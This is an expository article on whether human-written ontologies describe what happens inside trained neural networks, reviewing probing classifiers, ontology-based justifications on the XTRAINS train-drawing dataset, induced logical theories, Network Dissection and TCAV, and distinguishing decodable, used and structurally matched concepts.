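# Do human-written ontologies describe what happens inside neural networks?

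## Ontologies, activations and what a match between them would mean

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of a domain. It consists of a vocabulary of concepts, relations that can hold between things, and axioms, which are sentences in a logical language that specify how the concepts and relations connect. People write ontologies so that people and programs can use the same terms in the same sense. A training procedure produces an artificial neural network by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the network turns inputs into useful outputs, and usually nobody specifies which concepts it should compute along the way. Since about 2017, some researchers have tried to explain trained networks by matching the numbers inside them to the concepts of an ontology. This presupposes that the networks work with those concepts or similar ones. Whether they do is an empirical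 question, but "match" can mean several things, and evidence for one kind of match is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

### What an ontology contains

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, define an ontology as a pair (V, A). The vocabulary V combines a set of concepts, each true or false of one thing at a time ("x is a boat"), with a set of relations between two things ("x carries y"). A is a set of assumptions about these concepts and relations, in the form of a logical theory. Here is a small invented ontology for a harbour, in the notation of description logic, the family of logics behind the Web Ontology Language (OWL):

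1. Trawler ⊑ FishingBoat: every trawler is a fishing boat.
2. FishingBoat ⊑ WorkingBoat ⊓ ∃carries.Gear: every fishing boat is a working boat that carries some fishing gear.
3. Ferry ⊑ WorkingBoat: every ferry is a working boat.
4. Ferry ⊓ FishingBoat ⊑ ⊥: nothing is both a ferry and a fishing boat.
5. Trawler(marta): the boat *Marta* is a trawler.

Axioms 1 to 4 are general and make up the TBox, or terminological box. Axiom 5 states a fact about one individual and belongs to the ABox, or assertional box. A reasoner, a program that draws logical consequences, can derive from these five axioms that *Marta* is a working boat, carries gear and is not a ferry, although none of the axioms states these facts directly. If someone adds "Ferry(marta)", the reasoner reports a contradiction.

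Another author might have listed the harbour's contents differently, sorting the boats by hull material or by owner. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023) make the same point in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*. Their example ontology describes a university in which every researcher is a person with a PhD and Bob is a researcher, and they note that the same domain could be formalised in other ways, at other levels of detail. So a network that fails to match one ontology of a domain may still match another.

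Real ontologies are far larger. The Gene Ontology describes what gene products do, and in which biological processes and parts of the cell they do it. SNOMED CT covers diseases, findings and procedures for use in health records. WordNet, a database of English words, groups synonyms and links the groups by relations such as "is a kind of". It has little of the logical apparatus above, but researchers often use its hierarchy as an ontology.

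### Activations, probes and the appeal of ontologies

Suppose the harbour office trains a network on photographs to output a number near 1 for a working boat and near 0 for anything else. The network consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given photograph, so a layer of n neurons produces a vector of n activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from these activations. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), f is the network, f_l(x) is the vector that layer l produces for input x, and the probe g uses f_l(x) to predict some property z, here whether the photograph shows a fishing boat. A researcher runs labelled photographs through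 f, records the vectors, trains g on the vectors and labels without changing f, and measures g's accuracy.

Ontologies are appealing because a person cannot say what a vector of several thousand numbers means. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argued that justifying a network's output requires a language of understandable concepts and relations, and that an ontology supplies one. They call a probe for a single concept of the ontology a mapping network. The ontology also sets the level of detail. One could describe a photograph of *Marta* by its edges and patches of colour, by the winch on her stern, or as a trawler, and a harbour master will usually want only one of these descriptions. Confalonieri and Guizzardi add that an ontology lets a system move between general and specific terms to suit different readers.

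After the probes indicate which concepts are present, a reasoner can search for a justification, which de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite define as a minimal set of axioms and observations that entails the network's output. If a probe indicates a fishing boat in photograph p and the network outputs "working boat", the justification consists of FishingBoat(p) and axiom 2. The conclusion doesn't follow without both, and axiom 1 is left out because it is unnecessary. The procedure is automatic once someone has written the ontology and labelled enough photographs for the probes.

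### Decodable, used, structurally matched

The weakest claim is that the ontology's concepts are decodable, meaning that probes can predict them from the activations. Even this claim needs care, because a high score may reflect the probe more than the network. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes trained on networks with randomised weights still recovered a significant amount of information. He also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang (2019), who trained a probe on random labels that it could learn only by memorising, then subtracted its accuracy on these from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes, which only weigh and add up activations, and smaller for more complex probes. However, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite hold that linear combinations are in general too weak to extract the concepts people put in ontologies, which makes it difficult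 to choose a probe.

Suppose that a linear probe finds FishingBoat in the harbour network almost without error and passes every such control. The network may still make no use of the concept. In the training photographs, nearly all working boats lie at the east quay with an orange crane behind them, and the output could depend on the crane alone. The activations would still contain traces of nets and winches, because earlier layers respond to lines and shapes of every sort. Researchers can test whether the network uses the concept with an intervention, which is an edit to the activations during a run. If a researcher edits the vector so that the probe's classification changes from "fishing boat" to "not a fishing boat", and the network's output stays the same, then FishingBoat is decodable but, as far as that edit can show, unused.

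This worry has experimental support. In an experiment that Belinkov summarises, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models on data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations. Belinkov also cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the easier a property was to extract, the more the model's predictions tended to be consistent with it. But that is a correlation over the cases they tried, so we can't infer from it that a model uses a property in a new case just because a probe can decode it.

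Philosophers also draw this distinction. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree doesn't need to use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example to argue that a system can share a great deal of information with a variable in its environment without having a state that represents that variable, meaning one whose content affects later processing. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, turns this requirement into a two-part definition. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating that part eliminates or changes the concept's role in the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before.

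*Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the criteria of Harding (2023), who requires that the network use the activations and also that they could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input. The paper rejects the misrepresentation condition on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Errors are informative in practice whichever definition is right. If a ferry with crates on its deck produces the activations typical of a fishing boat, and the network then makes the errors we would expect if it were treating the ferry as a fishing boat, that is some evidence that the network relies on those activations.

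A network can use an ontology's concepts without following its axioms, but a justification that includes axioms seems to claim both. Suppose that in another harbour network, editing either Trawler or FishingBoat changes the output, so the network uses both concepts. It computes Trawler from the shape of the stern and FishingBoat from the crates on deck, and each feeds the output by its own route. When a researcher switches Trawler on, the output rises and FishingBoat stays off. Axiom 1 forbids this combination, but nothing in the network prevents it. A structural match would also require the ontology's relations to hold between the internal variables, so that trawlers count as working boats in the network *because* they count as fishing boats.

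Two accurate probes will agree with axiom 1 on nearly every photograph, whatever the network does with the two concepts, because every trawler in the photographs is a fishing boat. To learn about the network, one has to vary one concept without the other, using either an edit or unusual inputs. Later work on causal abstraction states formally what should then happen. Layer order is a further complication because an axiom doesn't specify an order of computation, but a network that computes Trawler in an early layer and FishingBoat in a later one can only pass influence from Trawler to FishingBoat.

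Keser and colleagues instead infer structure from the distances between vectors that represent concepts. In their example, a network might group frog, cat, dog and horse by biology, with the three mammals together, or by the typical background of the pictures. All four concepts would be present either way, but only the biological grouping would match a zoologist's ontology. These distances can show how a network arranges its concepts, but not whether the arrangement affects any output.

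### What the ontology leaves out

Suppose the harbour ontology's concepts are decodable and used, and its relations hold inside the network. The network might still raise its output for the orange crane, for which the ontology has no word. The match would then be real but incomplete. Completeness is a separate question because it concerns what the network uses *besides* the ontology's concepts, which probes for those concepts cannot show. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that concept-based probing can identify only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, raise a related difficulty for methods that label single neurons from a list. These methods give accurate explanations only if the list is comprehensive, and comprehensive lists with matching images are hard to find.

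If an ontology lacks the concept of a crane, someone can easily add it and label some photographs. Other gaps may not be fixable this way. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and he concludes that networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts. Part of his evidence is work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), which indicates that image classifiers use predictive texture patterns that people do not. Detecting a gap is much easier than proving that none exists, and it doesn't require naming what is missing. If two photographs match on every variable in the ontology but the network's outputs differ, something outside the ontology caused the difference.

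Several methods try to depend less on a fixed list of concepts, and the word "induction" turns up for three quite different ones.

- Concept induction searches for the expression in an existing ontology's vocabulary, such as "working boat that carries gear", that best describes the inputs activating a neuron; *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) sketched an early form for a network's classifications and planned to extend it to hidden neurons.
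- An induced theory is a set of axioms learned from a network's outputs and probes, as in the work of Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, where people still choose the concepts that the axioms connect.
- An induced ontology takes the categories themselves, and sometimes their relations, from the network, and Keser and colleagues go part of the way by extracting a hierarchy above a set of bottom-level concepts that people supply.

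### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

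Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A useful explanation may not be faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, because the nicer-looking ones go with correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model worked.

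This confusion is especially likely with explanations from ontologies, because their axioms are true and their proofs are valid. "The photograph shows a fishing boat, and every fishing boat is a working boat" is an excellent reason to believe that the photograph shows a working boat, but it is a false account of the network if the network responded to the crane. The reasoner guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises. For the account to be faithful, the network must have used each concept in it, each axiom must correspond to a step in the computation, and nothing that mattered to that output may be missing. Jacovi and Goldberg think that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and ask for degrees of it. That seems right here too, but one then has to say which of these conditions an explanation meets and how closely.

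De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe their justifications as plausible accounts of how a network might have reached its output, not necessarily of how it did. They defend this by comparing ontologies to coordinate systems, arguing that a person can describe the same geometric phenomenon in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and that both descriptions are meaningful even if neither matches how the person understands it internally. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to ontologies, because Cartesian and polar coordinates translate into each other without loss, and nobody has shown that an ontology and a layer of activations do. Ferreira and colleagues make a stronger claim about induced theories. They claim to have evidence that these theories are faithful to the representations the networks learned, and that evidence comes from a synthetic image task.

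How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for, which the literature often leaves vague. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, reviewed nine papers that connect networks to human concepts and found it unclear whether the goal was to understand the model or to give people explanations they could act on in their own field. A plausible explanation may be enough for a harbour clerk who wants a reason to put in a letter, but an engineer who needs to know whether the network will still work after someone repaints the crane needs a faithful one.

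## Controlled tests on networks that classify drawings of trains

Researchers at NOVA University Lisbon built a test case in which they knew the right ontology in advance. They wrote an ontology of toy trains, had a program draw the trains, and labelled the drawings by the ontology's definitions. *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite, 2020) describes the resulting dataset, XTRAINS, which has 500,000 images of 152 by 152 pixels. Each image shows a sketched train over a fragment of a photograph. The program varies the number of wagons, their length, walls and roofs, the size of the wheels, the tilt of the train and the geometric figures inside each wagon. It also leaves out up to 10% of the train's pixels as noise.

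In this ontology a wagon with a circle inside is a passenger car, a wagon with other figures inside is a freight wagon, and a wagon with two walls on each side is a reinforced car. Three types of train build on these, with ⊔ for "or" and ≡ for "is the same as":

- TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain. A train with a passenger car and a reinforced car is a war train, and an empty train has only empty wagons.
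- TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain. One long passenger car, or two passenger cars of any length, make a passenger train. A long freight train is both long (two long wagons, or three of any length) and a freight train (two freight wagons).
- TypeC ≡ RuralTrain ⊔ MixedTrain. A mixed train has a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon. A rural train has an empty wagon, a loaded wagon and no long wagons.

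The program records simple attributes, such as the number of wagons, while it draws. A reasoner derives others, such as LongTrain, from the axioms. Any network that sorts these trains correctly must therefore compute a function that the ontology defines, and the open question is how it does so. The random backgrounds also favour ontologies, because nothing in them can stand in for a type of train as the orange crane stood in for working boats.

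### Which concepts the probes found

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained three convolutional networks, a standard design for images, one each to recognise train types A, B and C. Each network had its own architecture, learned from 25,000 images and correctly classified about 99% of 10,000 test images. The only labels the networks received during training were for their types. They had no access to the ontology or to labels for concepts such as LongTrain, so if they computed such a concept, they did so because it helped them classify the images.

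The study's main hypothesis is the assumption behind ontology-based explanation in testable form: if a human concept is relevant to a network's task, one should be able to relate it to the network's activations. "Relevant" has a formal definition here. Let T be the ontology's TBox, and let ⊨ mean "entails". A concept C₁ is relevant to a concept C₂ if there is some set A of simple facts, or negations of simple facts, for which three things hold:

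1. (T, A) ⊭ C₂(x): the facts do not yet show that x is a C₂.
2. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊨ C₂(x): they do show it once we add that x is a C₁.
3. (T, A ∪ {C₁(x)}) ⊭ ⊥: the addition causes no contradiction.

For example, LongTrain is relevant to TypeB. Knowing only that x is a freight train doesn't tell us whether it is of type B, but if we also know that x is long, the axioms determine whether it is. Condition 3 excludes contradictions, which entail everything and would otherwise make any concept relevant to any other. A concept is relevant to a *network* if it is relevant to the concept that the network outputs. This definition refers only to the ontology, so two networks with the same task have the same relevant concepts, even if they work differently inside. The hypothesis therefore predicts what is in a network's activations from axioms that the network never received.

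To test it, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose 11 concepts: whether the train has a freight wagon, a long wagon, a reinforced car or an open-roofed car, and whether it is a war, empty, passenger, long, freight, rural or mixed train. For each concept and each main network, they trained a tiny mapping network with either a single neuron or three layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. Its input was the roughly 10,500 activations in and just before the dense layers, the final part of the main network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole preceding layer. They used 800 labelled images for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

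Mapping networks typically identified relevant concepts most accurately and irrelevant ones least accurately. None could identify the open-roofed car, which is visible in the drawings but irrelevant to all three types. They recognised reinforced cars better from the activations of the type A network, for which the concept is relevant, than from the activations of the other two networks. This comparison is more convincing than a single high score because the concept and the kind of probe stay the same and only the main network changes. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from what each main network keeps.

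Two results went against the prediction. The long wagon is relevant to type B, but the mapping networks extracted it less well from the type B network than other relevant concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggest that it is redundant for a network that has already learned LongTrain and PassengerTrain. They could also extract LongTrain from the type C network, although it is irrelevant to type C. They attribute this to a bias in the data, where most type C trains are long. Both explanations are reasonable, but the first weakens the hypothesis, because a missing concept then counts against it only when someone can show that the concept was not redundant.

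Some of the decodability also follows almost directly from the classification task. Every war train is of type A, so the last layers of the type A network must separate war trains from most other trains for the output to be right. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's search procedure, Input Reduce, gives some idea of how much this matters. It works backwards from the output layer and repeatedly discards the least useful 20% of the activations. On average, mapping networks needed only 5% of their original inputs to do about as well as before. For war trains, 4 of 10,480 activations were enough for an accuracy of 99.3%, and for empty trains 2 were enough. PassengerTrain took 1,107 activations in the type B network and reached 94.3%, even though the ontology defines being a passenger train as one of the two ways of being type B. The type B network may not have a compact internal variable for that concept.

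A mapping network could also score well by exploiting a meaningless correlation. To check for this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite moved a grey square across each image, fed the image to the main network, and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. In one example, the output for "has a passenger car" dropped when the square covered the wagon with the circle. In another, the train had two long wagons, and the output for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square partly covered both. They made 1,200 maps of these changes, from 12 mapping networks and 100 images, and could make sense of the map in 94% of the images. This is good evidence that the mapping networks respond to the right parts of the drawings, although it rests on the researchers' visual judgement. It does not show whether the main network uses these concepts, because the researchers tracked the mapping network's output,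 not the main network's.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained convolutional networks from scratch to recognise the same concepts directly from the images. The mapping networks usually did better, especially with few labelled images, even though the researchers could choose the best of 22 convolutional designs. They conclude that the activations are in a sense closer to the human concepts than the pixels are. That seems right if "closer" means that a small mapping network needs fewer examples to learn the concepts from the activations than a convolutional network needs to learn them from the images.

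### Justifying a type B train

The mapping networks supply the observations for a justification. Suppose the type B network correctly classifies a drawing i₁ as type B. From the output and the ontology alone, we can infer only that i₁ is a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks then indicate that it is long, that it is a freight train and that it is not a passenger train. The reasoner returns this justification:

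1. LongTrain(i₁), from one mapping network.
2. FreightTrain(i₁), from another.
3. LongFreightTrain ≡ LongTrain ⊓ FreightTrain, so i₁ is a long freight train.
4. TypeB ≡ PassengerTrain ⊔ LongFreightTrain, so i₁ is of type B.

The observation that i₁ is not a passenger train is absent because the proof doesn't need it.

Only lines 1 and 2 depend on the network. Lines 3 and 4 are axioms that people wrote, and the entailment would hold even if the network had never combined length with freight. If the network raised its output for any train with three or more wagons, and its activations contained traces of the freight figures that had no effect, the mapping networks would still produce lines 1 and 2, and the reasoner would return the same proof. A person could also supply those two lines by looking at the drawing.

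De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite generated justifications for 1,000 images of the relevant type for each network. They counted a justification as correct if the mapping networks had identified every concept in it correctly. All the justifications were correct for 85.5% of type A images, 94.2% of type B and 90.6% of type C. Only some were correct for another 14.3%, 2.1% and 8.9%, respectively. The reasoner found no justification for 3% of the type B images. These percentages measure whether the justifications are true of the trains, and a justification can be correct in this sense while completely misdescribing the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite claim only that their justifications are plausible, and liken them to the reasons people work out for a choice only after someone asks.

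### Theories learned from the network's outputs

In a justification, people supply the axioms. Ferreira and colleagues tried to learn them instead, so that the network's behaviour would determine how the concepts fit together. The procedure begins with mapping networks for a chosen set of concepts, and it keeps only those with at least 90% accuracy. The researchers then run 3,000 images through the main network. The mapping networks' outputs become background knowledge, BK, a list of facts such as "image 17 shows a long train". Images that the main network accepts become positive examples and the rest become negative examples. A program called DL-Learner searches for a theory H such that

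- BK ∪ H ⊨ TypeB(c) for every positive example c, and
- BK ∪ H ⊭ TypeB(c) for every negative example c,

and likewise for the other types. The researchers chose a version of the search that favours short theories.

With the same 11 concepts, the most frequent result over 20 repetitions matched the ontology exactly for types A and C. For type B it was (FreightTrain ⊓ LongTrain) ⊔ (PassengerTrain ⊓ ¬EmptyTrain), where ¬ means "not". The ¬EmptyTrain condition seems redundant, because a train with a passenger car is never empty, but it may compensate for images in which the mapping networks wrongly detected both concepts. On average, the theories used only 3 of the 11 concepts to define each type, so the search discarded irrelevant ones.

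Ferreira and colleagues measured the quality of a theory with two fidelity scores. The main fidelity is the share of test images on which the theory, applied to the mapping networks' outputs, gives the same classification as the main network. The dataset fidelity leaves the network out altogether: it is the share of images on which the theory, applied to the dataset's concept labels, gives the dataset's own classification. In lecture slides on this work, Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, report these main fidelities for different sets of concepts:

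| Concepts available | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original concepts | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Concepts about whole trains | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Concepts about wagons | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Five unsuitable concepts | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

We should expect high scores like those in the first two rows from any accurate network. The main networks were right about 99% of the time, so a correct definition of the task, given accurate observations, will agree with them about 99% of the time however they compute their answers. Main fidelity therefore measures agreement between outputs, and it can't show that the theory's intermediate concepts correspond to intermediate steps in the network.

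To check that the search could not produce a good-looking theory from just any concepts, Ferreira and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random sets of five concepts from the ontology. Average main fidelity fell to 72.6%. For the unsuitable set in the table, the theory for type A was that every train belongs to it, which scores about 50%. The choice of concepts therefore matters, but average dataset fidelity, which does not involve the networks, also fell, to 71.9%. This second drop shows that the random concepts are too poor to define the types of train, regardless of what the networks had learned.

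The theory for type B, in the last row of the table, was "at least three wagons, or a long freight train". It omits passenger trains as a separate case, but it still agreed with the network on 92.5% of images. Most wagons in XTRAINS carry freight, so a train with three wagons is usually a long freight train. The three-wagon shortcut I imagined above is therefore a fairly good rule for these drawings, and a fidelity above 90% isn't enough to exclude something like it.

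The wagon-level theories put de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's comparison of ontologies with coordinate systems to a small test. The theory for type A was

(∃has.PassengerCar ⊔ ¬∃has.FreightWagon) ⊓ (∃has.ReinforcedCar ⊔ ¬∃has.PassengerCar).

If a train has a passenger car, it satisfies the first bracket, and the second requires a reinforced car, so it is a war train. If it has no passenger car, it satisfies the second bracket, and the first rules out freight wagons, so every wagon is empty. On the actual drawings, the formula therefore describes the same trains as "war train or empty train" without using either concept. The two descriptions translate into each other here, as Cartesian and polar coordinates do, so we cannot tell from the network's outputs whether it has an internal variable for war trains or only variables for kinds of wagon.

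Theories also have higher main fidelity when the mapping networks are more accurate. When Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of images used to train these networks between 50 and 1,200, main fidelity and the networks' average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82.

### Fifty networks and four traffic signals

Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether the procedure reveals anything about the network that isn't already in the labels. They added four traffic signals to the XTRAINS images, at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. A signal is on if it contains a symbol. They arranged the data so that at least one top signal is on exactly when at least one bottom signal is on. The task is to output On if any signal is on, and a network can do this by using the top pair, the bottom pair or some mixture. They trained 50 networks on this task, each with an accuracy of at least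 90%.

They first induced a theory for each network from the dataset's labels for the four signals, without mapping networks. The result was always the same rule:

On ≡ BottomLeftOn ⊔ BottomRightOn.

When Leite and colleagues used mapping networks instead, the theories differed. The rule contained the two top signals for 11 of the 50 networks (22%), the two bottom signals for 21 (42%), and other combinations for the remaining 18 (36%).

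Labels alone cannot reveal these differences, because both rules fit every image. A network that relies on the top pair gives the same outputs as one that relies on the bottom pair, apart from their mistakes, and the labels describe the images, which are the same for all 50. DL-Learner therefore received nearly identical data each time and had to choose between two rules of equal length. It always chose the bottom pair because of how the program searches, so its choice is not evidence of which pair a network relies on.

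Mapping networks break the tie because they use the network's activations. Suppose a network relies only on the bottom signals. Its activations will still indicate that *some* top signal is on, since this follows from the bottom pair, but they may carry little information about which one. A mapping network for TopLeftOn would then make so many mistakes that it would either miss the 90% threshold or make any rule that includes the concept less accurate, and the rule about the bottom signals would be chosen.

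This is the most persuasive result in the two studies because it distinguishes networks that behave alike. It also bears on the relevance hypothesis of 2021. The ontology for the modified images defines On by either the top pair or the bottom pair, so all four signals are relevant to it. If some networks ignored two of them, as the induced rules suggest, then relevance in the ontology poorly predicts what a particular network computes. Redundancy can again be used to defend the hypothesis, but it doesn't predict which pair a given network will treat as redundant.

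The mapping networks could find the bottom signals, but that alone doesn't show that the network relied on them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that probes can also recover properties that don't help with the task. One could test whether it did by showing each network images that break the dataset's rule, with only the top signals on. If the induced theories are right, the 11 networks with the top rule should output On and the 21 with the bottom rule should not. Members of the same group later edited activations directly to test such claims.

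People also chose the vocabulary in all of these experiments. A network might respond to the total amount of ink in the lower corners, and the closest available description would still be "a bottom signal is on". Ferreira's (2022) dissertation describes the method as inducing an ontology, but it induces only the logical relations between human-understandable concepts, so the result is an induced theory.

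### From drawn trains to other images

Matthias Fulde, who reviewed the paper by Ferreira and colleagues for a seminar at Goethe University Frankfurt in 2023, doubted that the results would carry over to realistic tasks. The trains' features take only a few distinct values, which makes them easy to separate and helps to explain the very high accuracies. Since the quality of a theory depends on the accuracy of the mapping networks, harder images could lead to much worse theories. He also thought the method would require too much labelling to be used on networks that recognise thousands of concepts, unless the labelling was automated.

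Fulde also objects that the paper gives no procedure for choosing which activations to probe. A probe for "wing" on the first layer of an aircraft classifier, for example, would have only lines and curves to work from, and these could equally belong to a conference table. Input Reduce, from the earlier study, does choose activations, but it trains a new mapping network at every step, which takes a lot of computation in a large network.

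De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected their method to have difficulties in less controlled settings, where mistaken observations or poorly chosen concepts could leave the reasoner with wrong justifications, no justifications, or facts that contradict the ontology. They mention known remedies, such as removing the fewest observations needed to make the rest consistent. But these remedies make the observations fit the ontology, so they would hide a real disagreement between the ontology and the network as easily as they would correct a faulty probe.

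XTRAINS differs most from ordinary image datasets in where its labels come from. A reasoner derived them from the ontology's axioms, so a theory learned from an accurate network could hardly have disagreed with the ontology about which trains are of type A. Photographs of boats are labelled by people, who may agree that a boat is a trawler without agreeing on a definition. If a network trained on such judgements yielded the axioms of an independently written ontology, the agreement would be much stronger evidence, because the labels would not have guaranteed it.

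## Matching neurons and directions to a given list of concepts

Unlike the train drawings, photographs and ordinary text don't come with an ontology that is correct by construction. Researchers who study networks trained on real data therefore usually start from a list of labelled concepts and look for the parts of the network that correspond to them. Two methods from 2017 established this approach. Network Dissection matches concepts to single neurons, and TCAV matches them to directions in a layer's activations. Most of the resulting evidence is correlational, showing which activations occur together with which concepts.

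### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The networks were convolutional, and a "unit" in such a network computes the same function at every position in the image, so its activations form a coarse map of the picture. For each unit k, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole dataset. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and called the part above the threshold M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the part of image x that people labelled with concept c, the unit's score for c is the intersection over union:

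IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Suppose a unit's active regions cover 500 pixels in a set of harbour photographs, the boats cover 1,500, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 500 + 1,500 − 200 = 1,800 pixels, and the score is 200/1,800, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score exceeded 0.04, and gave it the label with the highest score. This threshold is lenient. In the example, 80 shared pixels would be enough, although 84% of the active region would lie outside the boats. But a low score can also be misleading, because the active region is small by design. If the boats covered 10,000 pixels, a 500-pixel region lying entirely on boats would score only 0.05.

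*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without object labels. Its unit 150 was better at detecting airplanes than at outlining them. The regions where the unit responded had an overlap of 9.0% with airplanes. On photographs from another dataset, ImageNet, a simple threshold on the unit separated two classes of airplane from the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

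Freiesleben nevertheless argues that units often coactivate only weakly with the concepts they supposedly represent, and the same balanced accuracy figure partly supports him. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to airplanes and everything else, but only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit has the same error rate on both groups and the classes are of similar size, only about 1 in 85 of the photographs that activate it above the threshold shows an airplane. The name "airplane detector" fairly describes how this unit differs from others, but it is a poor guide to what is in the picture when the unit is active.

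How many units get a good label depends on the layer. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), raters looked at the image patches that most activated each unit in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, here trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted a human-written description for 194 of 256 units and judged Network Dissection's label to be descriptive for 71% of those, or roughly half of the layer. In the first layer, its labels suited about a fifth of the units. Most of the interpretable units in the first layer responded to colours or textures (55 of 57), while most of those in the last responded to parts, objects or scenes (151 of 194).

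In the network with the airplane detector, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 of the 1,825 concepts in the 2020 study's list, or about 5%. These were 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Often several units matched the same concept.

### Rotating a layer

Earlier work had found that random combinations of units were just as interpretable as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation Q to the activations f(x) of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each coordinate of Qf(x) was a mixture of all 256 units. The number of different concepts matched fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction.

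So the individual units were unusually well aligned with human concepts, which was a real discovery about this network. But a rotation loses no information, and if the next layer first reverses it, the network produces the same output for every input. Two networks can behave identically while one has five times as many matched concepts as the other, so the number of matched units is a poor measure of which concepts a network has. Ordinary training choices can also change this number. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of matches in AlexNet, while accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it.

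### TCAV

A linear probe doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, since it can combine units in any proportion. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used linear probes to define concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They called the resulting method TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

To find the vector for "striped", one collects some photographs of striped things and some random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. The next step measures how the network's score for a class, say zebra, responds to a small step in that direction. If h(a) is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations a, the sensitivity for an image x is

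S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists how quickly the score changes with each activation. With only two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations 0.1 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.04. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every zebra's score by a negligible amount still gets the maximum of 1.

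Any two sets of images yield some vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random photographs each time, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test excluded "dotted" as a concept for zebras in a layer where it had scored high in single runs.

They also built a test with an approximately known answer. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different rates of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see whether each relied on the picture or the caption. All four relied mostly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it for cucumbers varied with how reliable the captions were. TCAV scores followed the same pattern. By comparison, 50 people who looked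 at saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, picked the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time.

TCAV comes closer than Network Dissection to showing that a network uses a concept, because it measures how sensitive the output is to v. However, v may represent more than stripes. If most of the striped photographs also show grass, the boundary will partly separate photographs with grass from those without, and the zebra score may be sensitive to the grass. Repeating the test with other random photographs cannot remove this problem, because the striped photographs stay the same.

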